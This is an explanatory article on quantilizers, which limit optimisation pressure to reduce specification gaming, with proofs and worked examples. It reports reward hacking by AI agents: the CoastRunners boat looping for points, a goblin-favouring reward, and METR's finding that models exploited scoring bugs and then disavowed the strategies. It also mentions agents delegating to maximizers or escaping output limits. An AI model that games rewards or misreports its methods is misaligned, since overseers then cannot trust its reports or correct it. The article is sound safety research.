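# Quantilizers: keeping reinforcement-learning agents close to human behaviour and limiting how hard they optimise

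## Why an agent might do better by not maximising its reward

A quantilizer is a design for an artificial agent that limits how hard the agent pursues its objective. It picks at random among the better-scoring actions that a trusted source, such as a human doing the same job, might have taken, instead of always taking the highest-scoring action. AI safety researchers study the design because the objectives people write for machines are usually incomplete, and an agent that pursues an incomplete objective as hard as it can may do damage in ways that a less thorough agent would never have found. Much of the work concerns reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward.

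### A robot and a stain

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) uses a fictional office-cleaning robot to explain how such agents go wrong. A simplified version of that robot is enough to introduce the vocabulary of reinforcement learning.

The robot finds a stain on the floor. Its current situation is its **state**, and the things it can do there are its **actions**. In the state "stain", it can mop or drag a mat over the spot. Mopping takes it to the state "half-mopped", where it can finish the job or leave the room. The designers cannot watch the robot all day, so they base the reward on what a ceiling camera detects. The robot earns 10 points at the step when the camera stops detecting a stain, and nothing otherwise. The episode ends when the robot collects the points or leaves.

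A **policy** is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The **return** is the sum of the rewards the agent collects, with later rewards counting for less. How much less depends on the **discount factor** γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, covering the stain gives 10 points at once, for a return of 10. Mopping and then finishing gives nothing at the first step and 10 points at the second, for a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

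The **Q-value** of an action in a state is the expected return if the agent takes that action now and follows a given policy afterwards. If the robot's policy is to always finish mopping a half-mopped stain, mopping has a Q-value of 9. If its policy is to walk away half the time, mopping has a Q-value of 4.5. Covering the stain has a Q-value of 10 under either policy, because no further actions follow. An agent that takes the action with the highest Q-value will therefore cover the stain with the mat.

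### What the score leaves out

The designers wanted a clean floor and used the camera's points as a stand-in for one. The score they wrote down is the **proxy utility**, U. For each action, U is the Q-value computed from the camera's points. The harm that this score leaves out is the **hidden cost**, c, so the true value of an action is U − c. Suppose the stain soaks in under the mat and the designers would count that as a loss of 8 points. Covering is then worth 10 − 8 = 2 to them, while mopping is still worth 9. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) instead adds an unknown "implicit reward" to the explicit one, so the hidden cost is the negative of the implicit reward.

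The obvious repair is to subtract points for mats, but a designer can't list everything an agent might damage. Amodei and colleagues considered a similar repair for a robot that knocks over a vase in its path. A designer can penalise broken vases, but an office contains many other things the robot might break, short-circuit or scratch. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment implies indifference to the rest, and the agent may wreck the rest for a tiny gain on the task, such as the single point in the mat example.

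In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell on why the things an objective leaves out tend to suffer badly. If an objective depends on only some of the variables in a system, an optimiser will often push the others to extreme values, since doing so does not lower its score. If people care about one of those others, the "best" solution may be terrible.

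### Goodhart's law

A proxy can closely match what the designers want in ordinary use but still fail once an agent optimises it. Economists call this Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. Amodei and colleagues give the example of an office-cleaning robot. Normally, a robot that uses more bleach has probably cleaned more, but if it is rewarded for each litre it uses, it may pour the bleach down the drain.

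The law holds because true value is U − c, so proxy utility U equals true value plus hidden cost c. Ranking actions by U therefore favours both good actions and actions that cause harm the score ignores, and the ranking alone cannot separate the two. In the example, no action is truly worth more than 9, the value of a promptly cleaned floor, so any action that scores above 9 must have a hidden cost at least as large as the excess.

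Suppose an agent must choose among 1,000 plans for a task. For 990 of them, the proxy score equals the true value, and the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10. The other ten exploit a flaw in the scoring. Each has a proxy score of 12 but does 50 points of hidden harm. Someone who picks a plan at random has a 1 per cent chance of choosing an exploit, so the expected hidden harm is 0.5. An agent that picks the highest-scoring plan always chooses an exploit, which gives a true value of 12 − 50 = −38.

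The harm also grows with the number of plans the agent can consider. An agent that can think of only 50 of the plans, chosen at random, has about a 40 per cent chance of having an exploit among them. With 500 plans, the chance is above 99 per cent. Taylor and colleagues raise the more general worry that a more capable learner can be less likely to win a game in the intended sense, because it is better at finding loopholes.

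All of this depends on the exploits outscoring the honest plans. If the exploits had scored 6, the same agent would have picked the best honest plan. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* gives a partial mathematical answer to how often a proxy is safe in this way. It calls two reward functions unhackable if raising the expected return on one can never lower the expected return on the other. Over the set of all stochastic policies (policies that may mix their actions at random), a pair can be unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant, which makes it useless as a goal. The theorem shows that some change of policy will raise the proxy return and lower the true return, but it doesn't show whether training will ever find that change. Over a finite set of policies, useful unhackable pairs do exist.

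### A boat and some goblins

The standard example of a training run that did find it is in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent that the company trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Human players understand that the point is to finish the race quickly, ahead of the others. However, the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress round the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal, so they included the game in an internal benchmark.

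The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players. No boat could have scored as much by completing the course in the normal way, so the agent had passed the ceiling on honest play described above. DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward, meaning points given along the way to make a task easier to learn, and explains that these points changed which policy was optimal. The learning algorithm therefore correctly solved the problem that the points defined.

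A more recent case shows how small the flaw in a reward can be. In late 2025 users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI's staff began checking for verbal tics. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. An optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its uses of "goblin". OpenAI had trained that personality with a reward meant to favour a playful, nerdy style. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets the company audited, the reward tended to score answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than other answers to the same problems.

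The reward had a slight, unintended bias towards goblins, and training amplified it into a habit. The habit then appeared in answers where the Nerdy setting was off. OpenAI attributes this to transfer between the two conditions and to reusing model-written answers as training data. The company retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and had the same habit of mentioning creatures.

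The harm was trivial, and the account comes from OpenAI itself. The case is useful because the problem took much longer to notice than the boat's behaviour in the lagoon, which was obvious at a glance. One goblin in one answer looks charming, and the pattern became clear only across several generations of models.

Evaluations suggest that an agent can understand its designers' intentions without respecting them. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR reported that models in its own tests exploited bugs in the scoring code to get impossibly high scores, yet disavowed such strategies when its staff asked about them. It is less clear whether the problem becomes more frequent as models improve. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) found studies on both sides, but also found that more capable models use more sophisticated exploits.

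### Maximizer, satisficer, imitator

The agent that circled the lagoon approximates a **maximizer**, an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected proxy utility. No other agent does better when the hidden cost is zero everywhere. But a maximizer offers no protection when some actions do have a hidden cost, and among the 1,000 plans it ends at −38.

One alternative to maximising is satisficing, which the economist Herbert Simon introduced in 1955. A **satisficer** looks for an option that reaches a set threshold rather than the best one. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) surveys more than sixty years of work on the idea. It finds that satisficing typically does worse than optimising under risk, where the decision-maker knows the odds, but can do very well under uncertainty, where the odds are unknown. A designer who cannot say what the proxy leaves out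 is arguably closer to uncertainty than to risk.

For a powerful agent, though, a threshold restrains very little. Set it at 8 in the example of the 1,000 plans. About 198 honest plans clear it, and so do all ten exploits. The satisficer may take any of these, so its true value could be as high as 10 or as low as −38, and the rule is silent on which. Everything depends on the order in which the agent happens to search. Taylor and colleagues make this point about a proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom to build satisficing AI systems. Tell a clever system to make at least 1,234,567 paper clips with 99.9 per cent certainty, and the first plan it considers might be to make as many as physically possible, which passes easily. Bostrom himself acknowledged the flaw. MIRI's *New paper*, an announcement of later work on the problem, adds that a satisficer might build a maximizer and hand the job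 over, since that is a very effective way to reach a threshold. (Agents that also try not to overshoot their target are a different design, with a section of their own below.)

The threshold contains no information about how people ordinarily do the job. An **imitator** relies only on that information, copying the distribution of human behaviour and ignoring the proxy. OpenAI listed learning from human demonstrations among its remedies for the boat's behaviour, reasoning that the vast majority of people would try to complete the course. Human behaviour carries information that the designers never wrote down. For example, a cleaner who has never heard of the camera's points still mops the stain. According to Carey, imitation works if the demonstrations show everything the designers require but leave out of the utility function.

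The drawback is that an imitator is only as good as the people it copies. If they choose among the 1,000 plans at random, the imitator's average proxy score is about 5.1 and its expected hidden cost is 0.5, so its true value is roughly 4.6. That is far better than −38, but less than half of the 10 that the best honest plan would bring. Similarly, an imitator of average boat racers would finish the course at an average pace, because it would have learned nothing from the score about how to go faster.

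Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a compromise between imitating humans and maximising a proxy reward in 2015, and presented it as a workshop paper in 2016. Her quantilizer samples from the actions a human might take, keeping only the fraction that scores best on the proxy. The agent can then outperform the average human, while plans that a human would almost never choose stay unlikely, however high they score.

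## How a quantilizer chooses an action

A maximizer needs a list of possible actions and a proxy utility U to rank them by. A quantilizer also needs a **base distribution**, D, which gives the probability that a trusted source, such as a person doing the same job, would take each action. The designer sets a number q, above 0 and at most 1, and the agent samples from the best-scoring fraction q of D. For example, a **q-quantilizer** with q = 0.1 picks at random from the top tenth of what a person might do.

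### The rule

The agent chooses in five steps:

1. Rank the actions by expected proxy utility, best first.
2. Go down the ranking, adding up the probabilities that D gives the actions, until the total reaches q.
3. If the last action would take the total past q, keep only as much of its probability as fits.
4. Divide every kept probability by q, so that together they add up to 1.
5. Pick one action at random with these new probabilities.

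To write this as a formula, let T(a) be the total probability that D gives to the actions ranked above a. The probability that the quantilizer takes action a is then:

- D(a)/q, if T(a) + D(a) ≤ q
- (q − T(a))/q, if T(a) < q < T(a) + D(a)
- 0, if T(a) ≥ q

In the middle case, an action straddles the cut-off, so only part of its probability counts. The actions can be pictured as segments of a strip one metre long, ordered from best-scoring on the left to worst-scoring on the right. Each segment is as long as its action's probability under D. The agent picks a random point in the first q metres and takes the action whose segment contains it. The straddling action's segment lies only partly within those q metres.

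The formula never gives an action more than 1/q times its probability under D. The safety guarantee in the next section depends on this limit.

If several actions tie at the cut-off score, the quantilizer also needs a tie-breaking rule. Carey lets the designer order the tied actions arbitrarily, while *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) uses a rule that shares the remaining probability among them in proportion to D. Both rules give the same expected proxy utility, but the proportional rule has the small advantage that the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on an arbitrary ordering.

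### Five actions

Suppose an agent has five possible actions, A to E. (Action D is unrelated to the distribution D.) The table gives each action's proxy score and its probability under the base distribution and under three quantilizers.

| Action | U | Base distribution (q = 1) | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
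| D | 5 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0 |
| E | 20 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Expected U | | 2.25 | 3.3 | 6.5 | 20 |

With q = 0.5, the quantilizer starts from the best action and keeps actions until their probabilities total 0.5. E, D and C contribute 0.01, 0.09 and 0.20, which total 0.30. B has a probability of 0.30, but only 0.20 of it fits, and A is excluded. Dividing by 0.5 doubles each of the kept probabilities, so the expected score is 0.4 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.18 × 5 + 0.02 × 20 = 3.3.

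With q = 0.1, actions D and E together make up exactly the top tenth, so the cut-off doesn't split any action and each of the two becomes ten times as likely. The expected score rises to 6.5, compared with 2.25 for an imitator and 20 for a maximizer.

E could be a clever idea that people seldom have, or it could be an exploit like the lagoon in the boat race. It scores 20 under U in either case. A maximizer always chooses E, while the 0.1-quantilizer chooses it one time in ten. These frequencies would be the same if E scored 20 million, because the rule uses only the order of the scores. Jermyn's definition in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) therefore requires only an ordering over outputs.

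The "top fraction" is a fraction of the probability under the distribution D, not of the list of actions. The top fifth of a list of five actions is E alone, but sampling from the top fifth of the probability selects E with probability 0.05, action D with 0.45 and action C with 0.50. This also protects the rule against padding of the list. If someone replaced E with a thousand trivial variants, the variants would share E's original probability of 0.01, and the agent would be no more likely to choose one of them than it was to choose E.

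At q = 1, the quantilizer imitates D exactly. As q shrinks towards 0, it comes to choose the best action in D's support, which is the set of actions with nonzero probability under D. In the example, it does this at q = 0.01 and all smaller values. If we added an action F that scored 1,000 but had zero probability under D, an unrestricted maximizer would take it, but a quantilizer would not at any value of q.

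MIRI applies the same reasoning to its worry about satisficers that delegate to a maximizer, arguing that delegating isn't necessarily a good way to sample from the top of D. If a person would delegate like this once in a million times, a 0.1-quantilizer will do it at most once in 100,000. This protection depends entirely on delegation being very unlikely under D.

### Where to cut

A quantilizer's performance depends on q. Suppose D gives equal probability to each of the 1,000 plans from the previous section, ten of which are exploits. A 0.5-quantilizer picks from the top 500, so it chooses an exploit 2 per cent of the time and has an average true value of about 6.6, compared with the imitator's 4.6. With q = 0.1, exploits make up a tenth of the plans it picks from, and the average falls to 4.8. With q = 0.01, only the exploits remain, and the average is −38, the same as the maximizer's.

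The best setting is near q = 0.3, where the average true value is about 7. To find this setting, a designer would need to know how many exploits there are and how much harm they do, but the designer doesn't have that information.

An agent could also discard the highest-scoring actions, for example by skipping the best 5 per cent and sampling from the next 10 per cent. In the example of the 1,000 plans, this removes all ten exploits and gives an average true value of about 9, but only because the exploits score above the sampled band. If they scored 9.3 instead of 12, they would fall inside it, and the agent would choose one a tenth of the time, just as the ordinary 0.1-quantilizer did. The worst case is no better either, because the band allows the same tenfold increase in an action's probability. In the example of the five actions, this method rules out E and lowers the expected score from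 6.5 to 4.

### Choosing from a batch of samples

A designer will rarely have a table of probabilities for every action a person might take. More often there is something to draw from, such as recordings of people at work or a generative model (a model trained to produce outputs like those in its training data). That is enough for a good approximation:

1. Draw N candidate actions from D.
2. Score each one with U.
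3. Return one at random from the best qN.

With q = 0.1 and 1,000 draws from the running example, about 10 draws will be action E and 90 will be action D. Those make up the best hundred, so the agent takes E about one time in ten, as the exact rule requires.

The cap on how much more likely an action can become also holds for a finite batch of any size N, as long as qN is a whole number and the draws actually come from D. On average the batch contains N × D(a) copies of an action a, and the best qN candidates can't contain more copies than the whole batch. Picking one of those qN at random therefore returns a with a probability of at most N × D(a) / (qN) = D(a)/q.

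A small batch tends to produce a lower-scoring action because it may include nothing from the top fraction q. With N draws, the chance of this is (1 − q)^N. For q = 0.1, that is 35 per cent with ten draws and 4 per cent with thirty. The smallest possible batch is 1/q draws, and returning the best of them is known as best-of-n sampling.

An agent that faces the same kind of decision many times can save computation by estimating the score at the cut-off once, from a large batch of candidates. For each decision, it then draws candidates one at a time until one beats that score, which takes 1/q draws on average. With q = 0.1, the agent generates and scores an average of ten candidates per action. With q = 0.000001, it needs a million, which would take more than eleven days at one second per candidate. Running the draws in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the amount of computation.

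The selection can also be done once, during training. Carey sorted recorded demonstrations by proxy reward and trained a neural network to imitate only the highest-scoring ones, so that the network could act without drawing a new batch each time. This leaves very little data to learn from. He had 380 recorded games of Video Pinball, so the top tenth is 38 games and the top hundredth is fewer than four. He also warned that a network trained this way only approximates the quantilizer's distribution, so it may do worse than a quantilizer should in theory.

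Scoring can also go wrong, because the rule ranks actions by *expected* utility and a single noisy trial is a poor estimate of it. Suppose half the candidates are a steady plan that always yields a utility of 6, and the other half are a gamble that yields 100 one time in twenty and otherwise nothing, for an average of 5. A true quantilizer with q = 0.025 would always choose the steady plan. An agent that scores each candidate by one trial and keeps the top 2.5 per cent will keep only gambles that happened to succeed. *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* demonstrates this problem in a related search method, which repeatedly draws a batch of candidates, keeps the top percentage and refocuses its distribution on them. When the evaluations are noisy, the method ends up optimising a quantile of the score instead of its average. Averaging several trials per candidate reduces the problem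 for a quantilizer but requires even more computation.

A quantilizer's selection step needs only a sampler, a scoring function and a sort. But nobody knows how to write down a distribution D over actions that is safe to draw from many times. LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical, buildable design, which seems too strong for the selection step but fairer for D.

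### Selection in bits

The strength of a quantilizer's selection can be measured in bits of information. Keeping the better half of D takes one bit, keeping the best quarter takes two, and in general a q-quantilizer applies log₂(1/q) bits. A 0.1-quantilizer applies about 3.3 bits, a 0.01-quantilizer about 6.6, and one that keeps the best millionth about 20.

When an agent quantilizes in stages, the bits from each stage add up. Keeping the top fifth of the output of the 0.5-quantilizer in the table raises the probability of action E from 0.02 to 0.10 and of action D from 0.18 to 0.90, which are the probabilities under the 0.1-quantilizer. Twenty rounds of keeping the better half would leave about the best millionth. A training method that keeps refitting to its own best samples can therefore gradually become a maximizer, even though each round looks mild. To stay a quantilizer, the agent has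 to measure its top fraction against the original base distribution D.

Each extra bit of optimisation doubles the number of draws needed, so 40 bits would take about a trillion. At a thousand draws a second, one decision would take about 35 years. Jermyn concludes that the small amount of optimisation gained this way probably can't compete with using bigger models and training them for longer.

How much a few bits of optimisation can achieve depends on D. If D consists of random motor commands for a coffee-making robot, nearly every sample leaves the robot twitching on the floor, and the agent would need an extremely small q to get any coffee. Suppose instead that D imitates people who steer the robot with a joystick and manage to make coffee about half the time. If U ranks actions that produce coffee above those that don't, one bit is enough to succeed every time, and a second bit can go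 towards making the coffee faster.

### Is it only a maximizer with short instructions?

One criticism of quantilizers is that they are, in practice, maximizers that can only choose strategies with short descriptions. If q is 2⁻ⁿ, the description can be at most n bits long, plus or minus a constant. Researchers had already considered controlling a powerful AI by restricting its inputs and outputs, and had generally found the idea unsatisfying. The critic argues that if quantilization amounts to the same thing, it fails too.

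The first half of the argument shows that the short-description maximizer does at least as well as the quantilizer. Suppose a fixed pseudo-random number generator produces a long list of strategies, fairly sampled from the base distribution. About one in 2ⁿ of them belongs to the top 2⁻ⁿ, so the first such strategy should appear within a small multiple of 2ⁿ entries. Its position on the list takes about n bits to write down, and a few more bits describe the generator and the instruction to carry out that entry. A maximizer with this many bits can therefore describe a strategy as good as those the quantilizer samples from, and it will choose that strategy or a better one.

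Conversely, suppose the base distribution gives each strategy with an n-bit description a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ, as it would if someone wrote programs by tossing a coin for each bit. A quantilizer with q slightly below 2⁻ⁿ will then return the best of these strategies or one that scores at least as well.

Both halves are plausible, but they compare the two agents only by their scores on the goal, which leave out the harm that was the reason for preferring a quantilizer. The second half also assumes a base distribution that favours short programs, and human behaviour is nothing like a random program. Suppose a harmful plan takes 20 bits to describe in a programming language, and a person would follow it one time in a trillion. A maximizer with a 20-bit allowance can take that plan with certainty, while a quantilizer that applies 20 bits of selection to human behaviour will take it at most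 about one time in a million.

The equivalence is much closer to holding if the descriptions use a code built from D. Each action gets a code log₂(1/D(a)) bits long, so actions people often take have short codes. A maximizer with an n-bit allowance can then reach only actions with a probability of at least 2⁻ⁿ under D. Even if it always takes the same one, it multiplies that action's probability by at most 2ⁿ, which is also the cap for a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ. In the running example, an allowance of 3.3 bits covers A, B and C, but action D needs 3.5. The maximizer therefore always takes C and scores 3, while the 0.1-quantilizer averages 6.5 under the same cap.

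So for a human-like D, the criticism restates the idea without refuting it. A quantilizer does resemble a maximizer with a small allowance, but the allowance limits departure from human behaviour, which the old proposals to restrict an AI's output did not measure. The two designs may also differ internally. A maximizer behind a narrow output channel still searches at full strength, and it would score higher if it found a way around the channel, for instance through a hardware flaw that lets a program alter memory it has no permission to access. Drawing a batch of human-like actions and sorting them involves no such search, unless the model that generates the actions does one itself.

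The critic is still right that a small number of bits alone is no protection. If D is uniform over computer programs, the quantilizer has whatever dangers short programs have. If a useful plan and a disastrous one are equally rare in human behaviour and both score near the top, no choice of q will let the agent reach the useful plan while keeping it away from the disastrous one. Jermyn reaches a similar conclusion about quantilizers built on generative models. He expects them to become more dangerous the more their power exceeds that of the model they sample from.

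## What the guarantee says and when it fails

A q-quantilizer can do more harm than the people it imitates, but if no action has a negative hidden cost, its expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of its base distribution D. Jessica Taylor proved this in a few lines in the paper that introduced quantilizers.

### The cost bound

Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. If all of action a's probability fits into the top fraction, Q(a) = D(a)/q. If action a straddles the cut-off, only the part of its probability that fits counts, so Q(a) is less than D(a)/q. If action a is below the cut-off, Q(a) = 0.

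So Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action. Multiplying both sides by the hidden cost c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected hidden cost, and the sum on the right is D's. The proof works only if c(a) is zero or more, because multiplying by a negative number would reverse the inequality. In MIRI's summary, the expected cost is at most ten times D's for a 0.1-quantilizer and a hundred times D's for a 0.01-quantilizer.

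The designer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful, because the bound holds for every non-negative cost function. Taylor's example of an agent with an incomplete goal is a stock trader whose goal is to make money, with nothing in it about avoiding a market crash. Suppose human traders cause an average of £1,000 a day in harm that the agent's score leaves out. A 0.1-quantilizer based on them will cause at most £10,000 a day on average, whether the harm comes from crashes, from misleading other traders or from something nobody has thought of.

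The same argument applies to the probability of any particular disaster, such as delegating to a maximizer. If every action that leads to the disaster has a cost of 1 and every other action has a cost of 0, the expected cost is the probability of the disaster.

The bound is a multiple of D's expected cost, so it is reassuring only if that cost is small. If the human traders did £1 million of harm a day, the 0.1-quantilizer could do £10 million. If D has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe, a 0.001-quantilizer could cause it every time without breaking the bound. The bound also applies only to the average, so it doesn't limit how bad a single unlucky draw can be.

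A looser rule could not give the same guarantee. If an agent takes some action with more than 1/q times its probability under D, and that action is the only harmful one, then the agent's expected cost is more than 1/q times D's. The bound therefore holds for every possible cost function only if the agent stays within the cap on every action. This is why the cost multiplier is defined by comparing probabilities action by action instead of by measuring some average distance from D.

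### Why no other rule scores higher

An imitator also stays within the cap, since its cost multiplier is 1. The case for quantilizing therefore depends on a further theorem, which states that no strategy with a cost multiplier of at most 1/q has a higher expected proxy utility than the q-quantilizer.

The cap limits the probability of each action a to D(a)/q. To maximise its expected proxy score, an agent should give the highest-scoring action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next highest, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. The quantilizer does this. To prove that this is optimal, let S be any other strategy that respects the cap, and let m be the proxy score of the action at the cut-off.

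- If an action scores above m, the quantilizer already takes it as often as the cap allows. Q(a) − S(a) is therefore zero or positive, and U(a) − m is positive.
- If an action scores below m, the quantilizer never takes it. Q(a) − S(a) is zero or negative, and U(a) − m is negative.
- If an action scores exactly m, U(a) − m is zero.

In each case the product (Q(a) − S(a)) × (U(a) − m) is zero or positive, so its sum over all actions is too. The probabilities in Q and S each add up to 1, so the terms in m cancel, leaving the quantilizer's expected U minus that of S. The quantilizer's expected U is therefore at least as high as that of S.

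In the running example, an agent that always takes action D scores 5. It raises that action's probability from 0.09 to 1, a multiplier of about 11. A quantilizer with the same multiplier has q = 0.09 and averages 6.67, because it also takes action E one time in nine.

The theorem extends from the proxy score to the true value if the designers want a guarantee and know only that D's expected hidden cost is at most k. In the worst case for a strategy with multiplier M, all the hidden cost falls on the action whose probability the strategy multiplies most, so the strategy's expected cost is kM. A quantilizer with q = 1/M has the same worst-case expected cost and a proxy score at least as high. So for any strategy, some quantilizer has an equal or better guarantee.

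Strategies that take actions outside D's support have no guarantee. Those actions have probability zero under D, so their hidden cost could be any size without affecting D's average. Carey points out that many attempts to blend imitation with optimisation have this problem. If actions form a continuous range, such as steering-wheel angles, each exact angle has probability zero under D. An algorithm that picks the one angle with the best weighted sum of proxy score and resemblance to the demonstrations therefore has an infinite cost multiplier, even if the angle is close to what a human would choose.

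"Optimal" here still means optimal for one particular worst-case problem. In a discussion of *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (Gillen, 2023), a commenter observed that almost any sensible way of restraining an agent is optimal for some problem of this kind. The relevance of the result therefore depends on whether designers face the problem that quantilizers solve, in which they know D's average hidden cost but nothing about where it lies.

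### Choosing q when one action is harmful

Suppose action E in the running example is an exploit with a hidden cost of 100, and the other four actions have no hidden cost. D takes E one time in a hundred, so D's expected hidden cost is 1.

| Agent | Expected U | Expected hidden cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator (q = 1) | 2.25 | 1 | 1.25 |
| q = 0.6 | 3.08 | 1.67 | 1.42 |
| q = 0.5 | 3.3 | 2 | 1.3 |
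| q = 0.3 | 4.17 | 3.33 | 0.83 |
| q = 0.1 | 6.5 | 10 | −3.5 |
| Maximizer | 20 | 100 | −80 |

As q falls, the expected score rises slowly at first, while the expected harm rises in proportion to 1/q. Each quantilizer in the table reaches the bound on expected harm exactly, because the best-scoring action causes all the harm. If the same expected harm had come from action A, which scores worst, any quantilizer with q = 0.6 or less would have avoided it completely.

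The best setting is q = 0.6, and a designer can find it without knowing that E is the culprit. Let F(q) be the sum of D(a)U(a) over the top fraction q, counting only the part of a straddling action that fits. The guaranteed net value is then

V(q) = (F(q) − k)/q

Lowering q removes the worst-scoring actions that remain. This raises V as long as those actions score less than V, just as dropping a below-average mark raises an average. At q = 1, V is 1.25 and action A scores 1, so the designer should remove A. At q = 0.6, V is 1.42 and the next action to remove is B, which scores 2, so the designer should stop.

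The calculation requires k, D's own expected hidden cost, and in this example underestimating k is much worse than overestimating it. A designer who overestimates it at 2 will set q = 1 and get an imitator, which achieves 0.17 points less value than the best setting. A designer who underestimates it at 0.1 will calculate that q = 0.01 guarantees a net value of 10, but the resulting agent will take E every time and end at −80.

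Gillen objects that designers know neither the cost function nor how much cost is too much, and proposes deriving q from data. His agent learns from examples of people at work to make probabilistic predictions of a policy's true utility. The designers then obtain a generalization bound, an upper limit on the predictor's average error on new cases of the same kind, for instance by testing the predictor on examples kept out of training. Selecting policies can multiply that average error by at most the cost multiplier. The agent chooses the distribution over policies with the best worst-case value, given how wrong the predictor could be. A more reliable predictor therefore permits a smaller q.

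Such bounds can be very loose. Gillen cites one that caps a handwritten-digit classifier's error at about 16 per cent, when its true error is probably around 1.8 per cent. A bound that is too high only makes the agent more cautious than it needs to be. Rare harms are a more serious problem. A test on 10,000 human decisions will probably include no example of a disaster that happens once in a million decisions, yet that disaster could account for nearly all of D's expected cost.

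Another commenter on Gillen's post expects that developers will always be tempted to lower q and let an agent optimise slightly more. Each step does little extra damage, so they may notice only afterwards that they have gone too far. Gillen hopes that people will be less inclined to adjust a calculated q than one they picked by hand. That seems optimistic when a competitor is getting better results with a smaller q.

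A recent theoretical result supports the general shape of the table. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) considers an agent whose proxy reward conveys only a limited amount of information about what people want. Unless that amount is astronomically large, a sufficiently capable maximizer causes a catastrophe and would have done better to ignore the proxy. Under the paper's assumptions, though, an agent that stays close enough to a baseline distribution can use the same flawed proxy to improve on present performance. The paper calls this Goldilocks' Law. A soft constraint keeps the paper's agent near the baseline, whereas a quantilizer has a sharp cut-off, but both can benefit from some optimisation pressure and do disastrously under too much.

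In other settings, no amount of optimisation improves on imitation. If E's hidden cost were 200 instead of 100, the imitator's net value would be 0.25 and every smaller q would do worse.

### When unseen effects can be good

The cost bound assumes that an action can be worse than its score but never better. Carey drops that assumption in a framework he calls the robust reward problem. The agent has a set of actions, an explicit reward U, a distribution D of human demonstrations and a set of possible implicit rewards. It doesn't know which implicit reward is real.

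If the implicit reward could be anything, no strategy would have a guaranteed minimum performance. Carey therefore assumes that the demonstrations are "k-adequate", which means that the average implicit reward under D is at least −k, or equivalently that D's expected hidden cost is at most k. Carey then looks for the strategy that performs best when the implicit reward is as bad as this assumption allows.

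Suppose no action can be more than b points better than its explicit reward. A q-quantilizer then guarantees at least

expected U − k/q − b(1 − q)/q

and, with the right q, no other strategy has a better guarantee. The formula follows from the cost bound. The quantity "b minus the implicit reward" is never negative, so it can play the part of a cost. Its average under D is at most b + k, so its average under the quantilizer is at most (b + k)/q, and rearranging gives the result. With b = 0, it reduces to the guarantee in the previous example.

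The extra term is needed because hidden benefits can offset hidden harms in the average under the distribution D. If actions A to D were each half a point better than they look, E could have a hidden cost of about 150 and the expected hidden cost under the distribution would still be 1. Small hidden benefits are enough to remove the advantage of quantilizing. In the running example with k = 1, imitation has the best guarantee once b exceeds 0.25.

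Next, suppose that an action can be at most L points worse than it looks, but better by any amount. A maximizer then guarantees the highest U minus L, and an imitator guarantees D's average U minus k. Carey proves that no strategy can guarantee more than the larger of these two numbers, so quantilizing cannot improve the guarantee. With L = 10 and k = 1, the maximizer in the running example guarantees 20 − 10 = 10 and the imitator 1.25. A 0.5-quantilizer guarantees only 3.3 − 10 = −6.7. In its worst case, actions B to E each have a hidden cost of 10, while A has a hidden benefit of 12.5. D's expected hidden cost is still 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12.5 = 1, but the quantilizer never takes A, so its expected hidden cost is the full 10.

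When neither harm nor benefit has a limit, only an exact imitator of D has any guarantee. Every other strategy takes some action more often than D does and another less often. A large harm from the first action can cancel a large benefit from the second under D, but not under the other strategy. For example, the 0.5-quantilizer raises B's probability from 0.30 to 0.40 and lowers A's from 0.40 to zero. If B does 1,000 points of hidden harm and A brings 750 of hidden benefit, the two cancel under D, but the quantilizer's expected loss is 400. Increasing the harm and benefit in proportion can make that loss arbitrarily large.

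This last case is plausible for an agent with wide powers. Ordinary actions may have large unintended consequences through long chains of cause and effect. People can't foresee these consequences, so the good and the bad roughly cancel. An agent that selects among those actions for some other reason could keep most of the harm and lose most of the benefit. According to MIRI's announcement, one limit Taylor identified is that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions under D tend to have either very high or very low expected utility.

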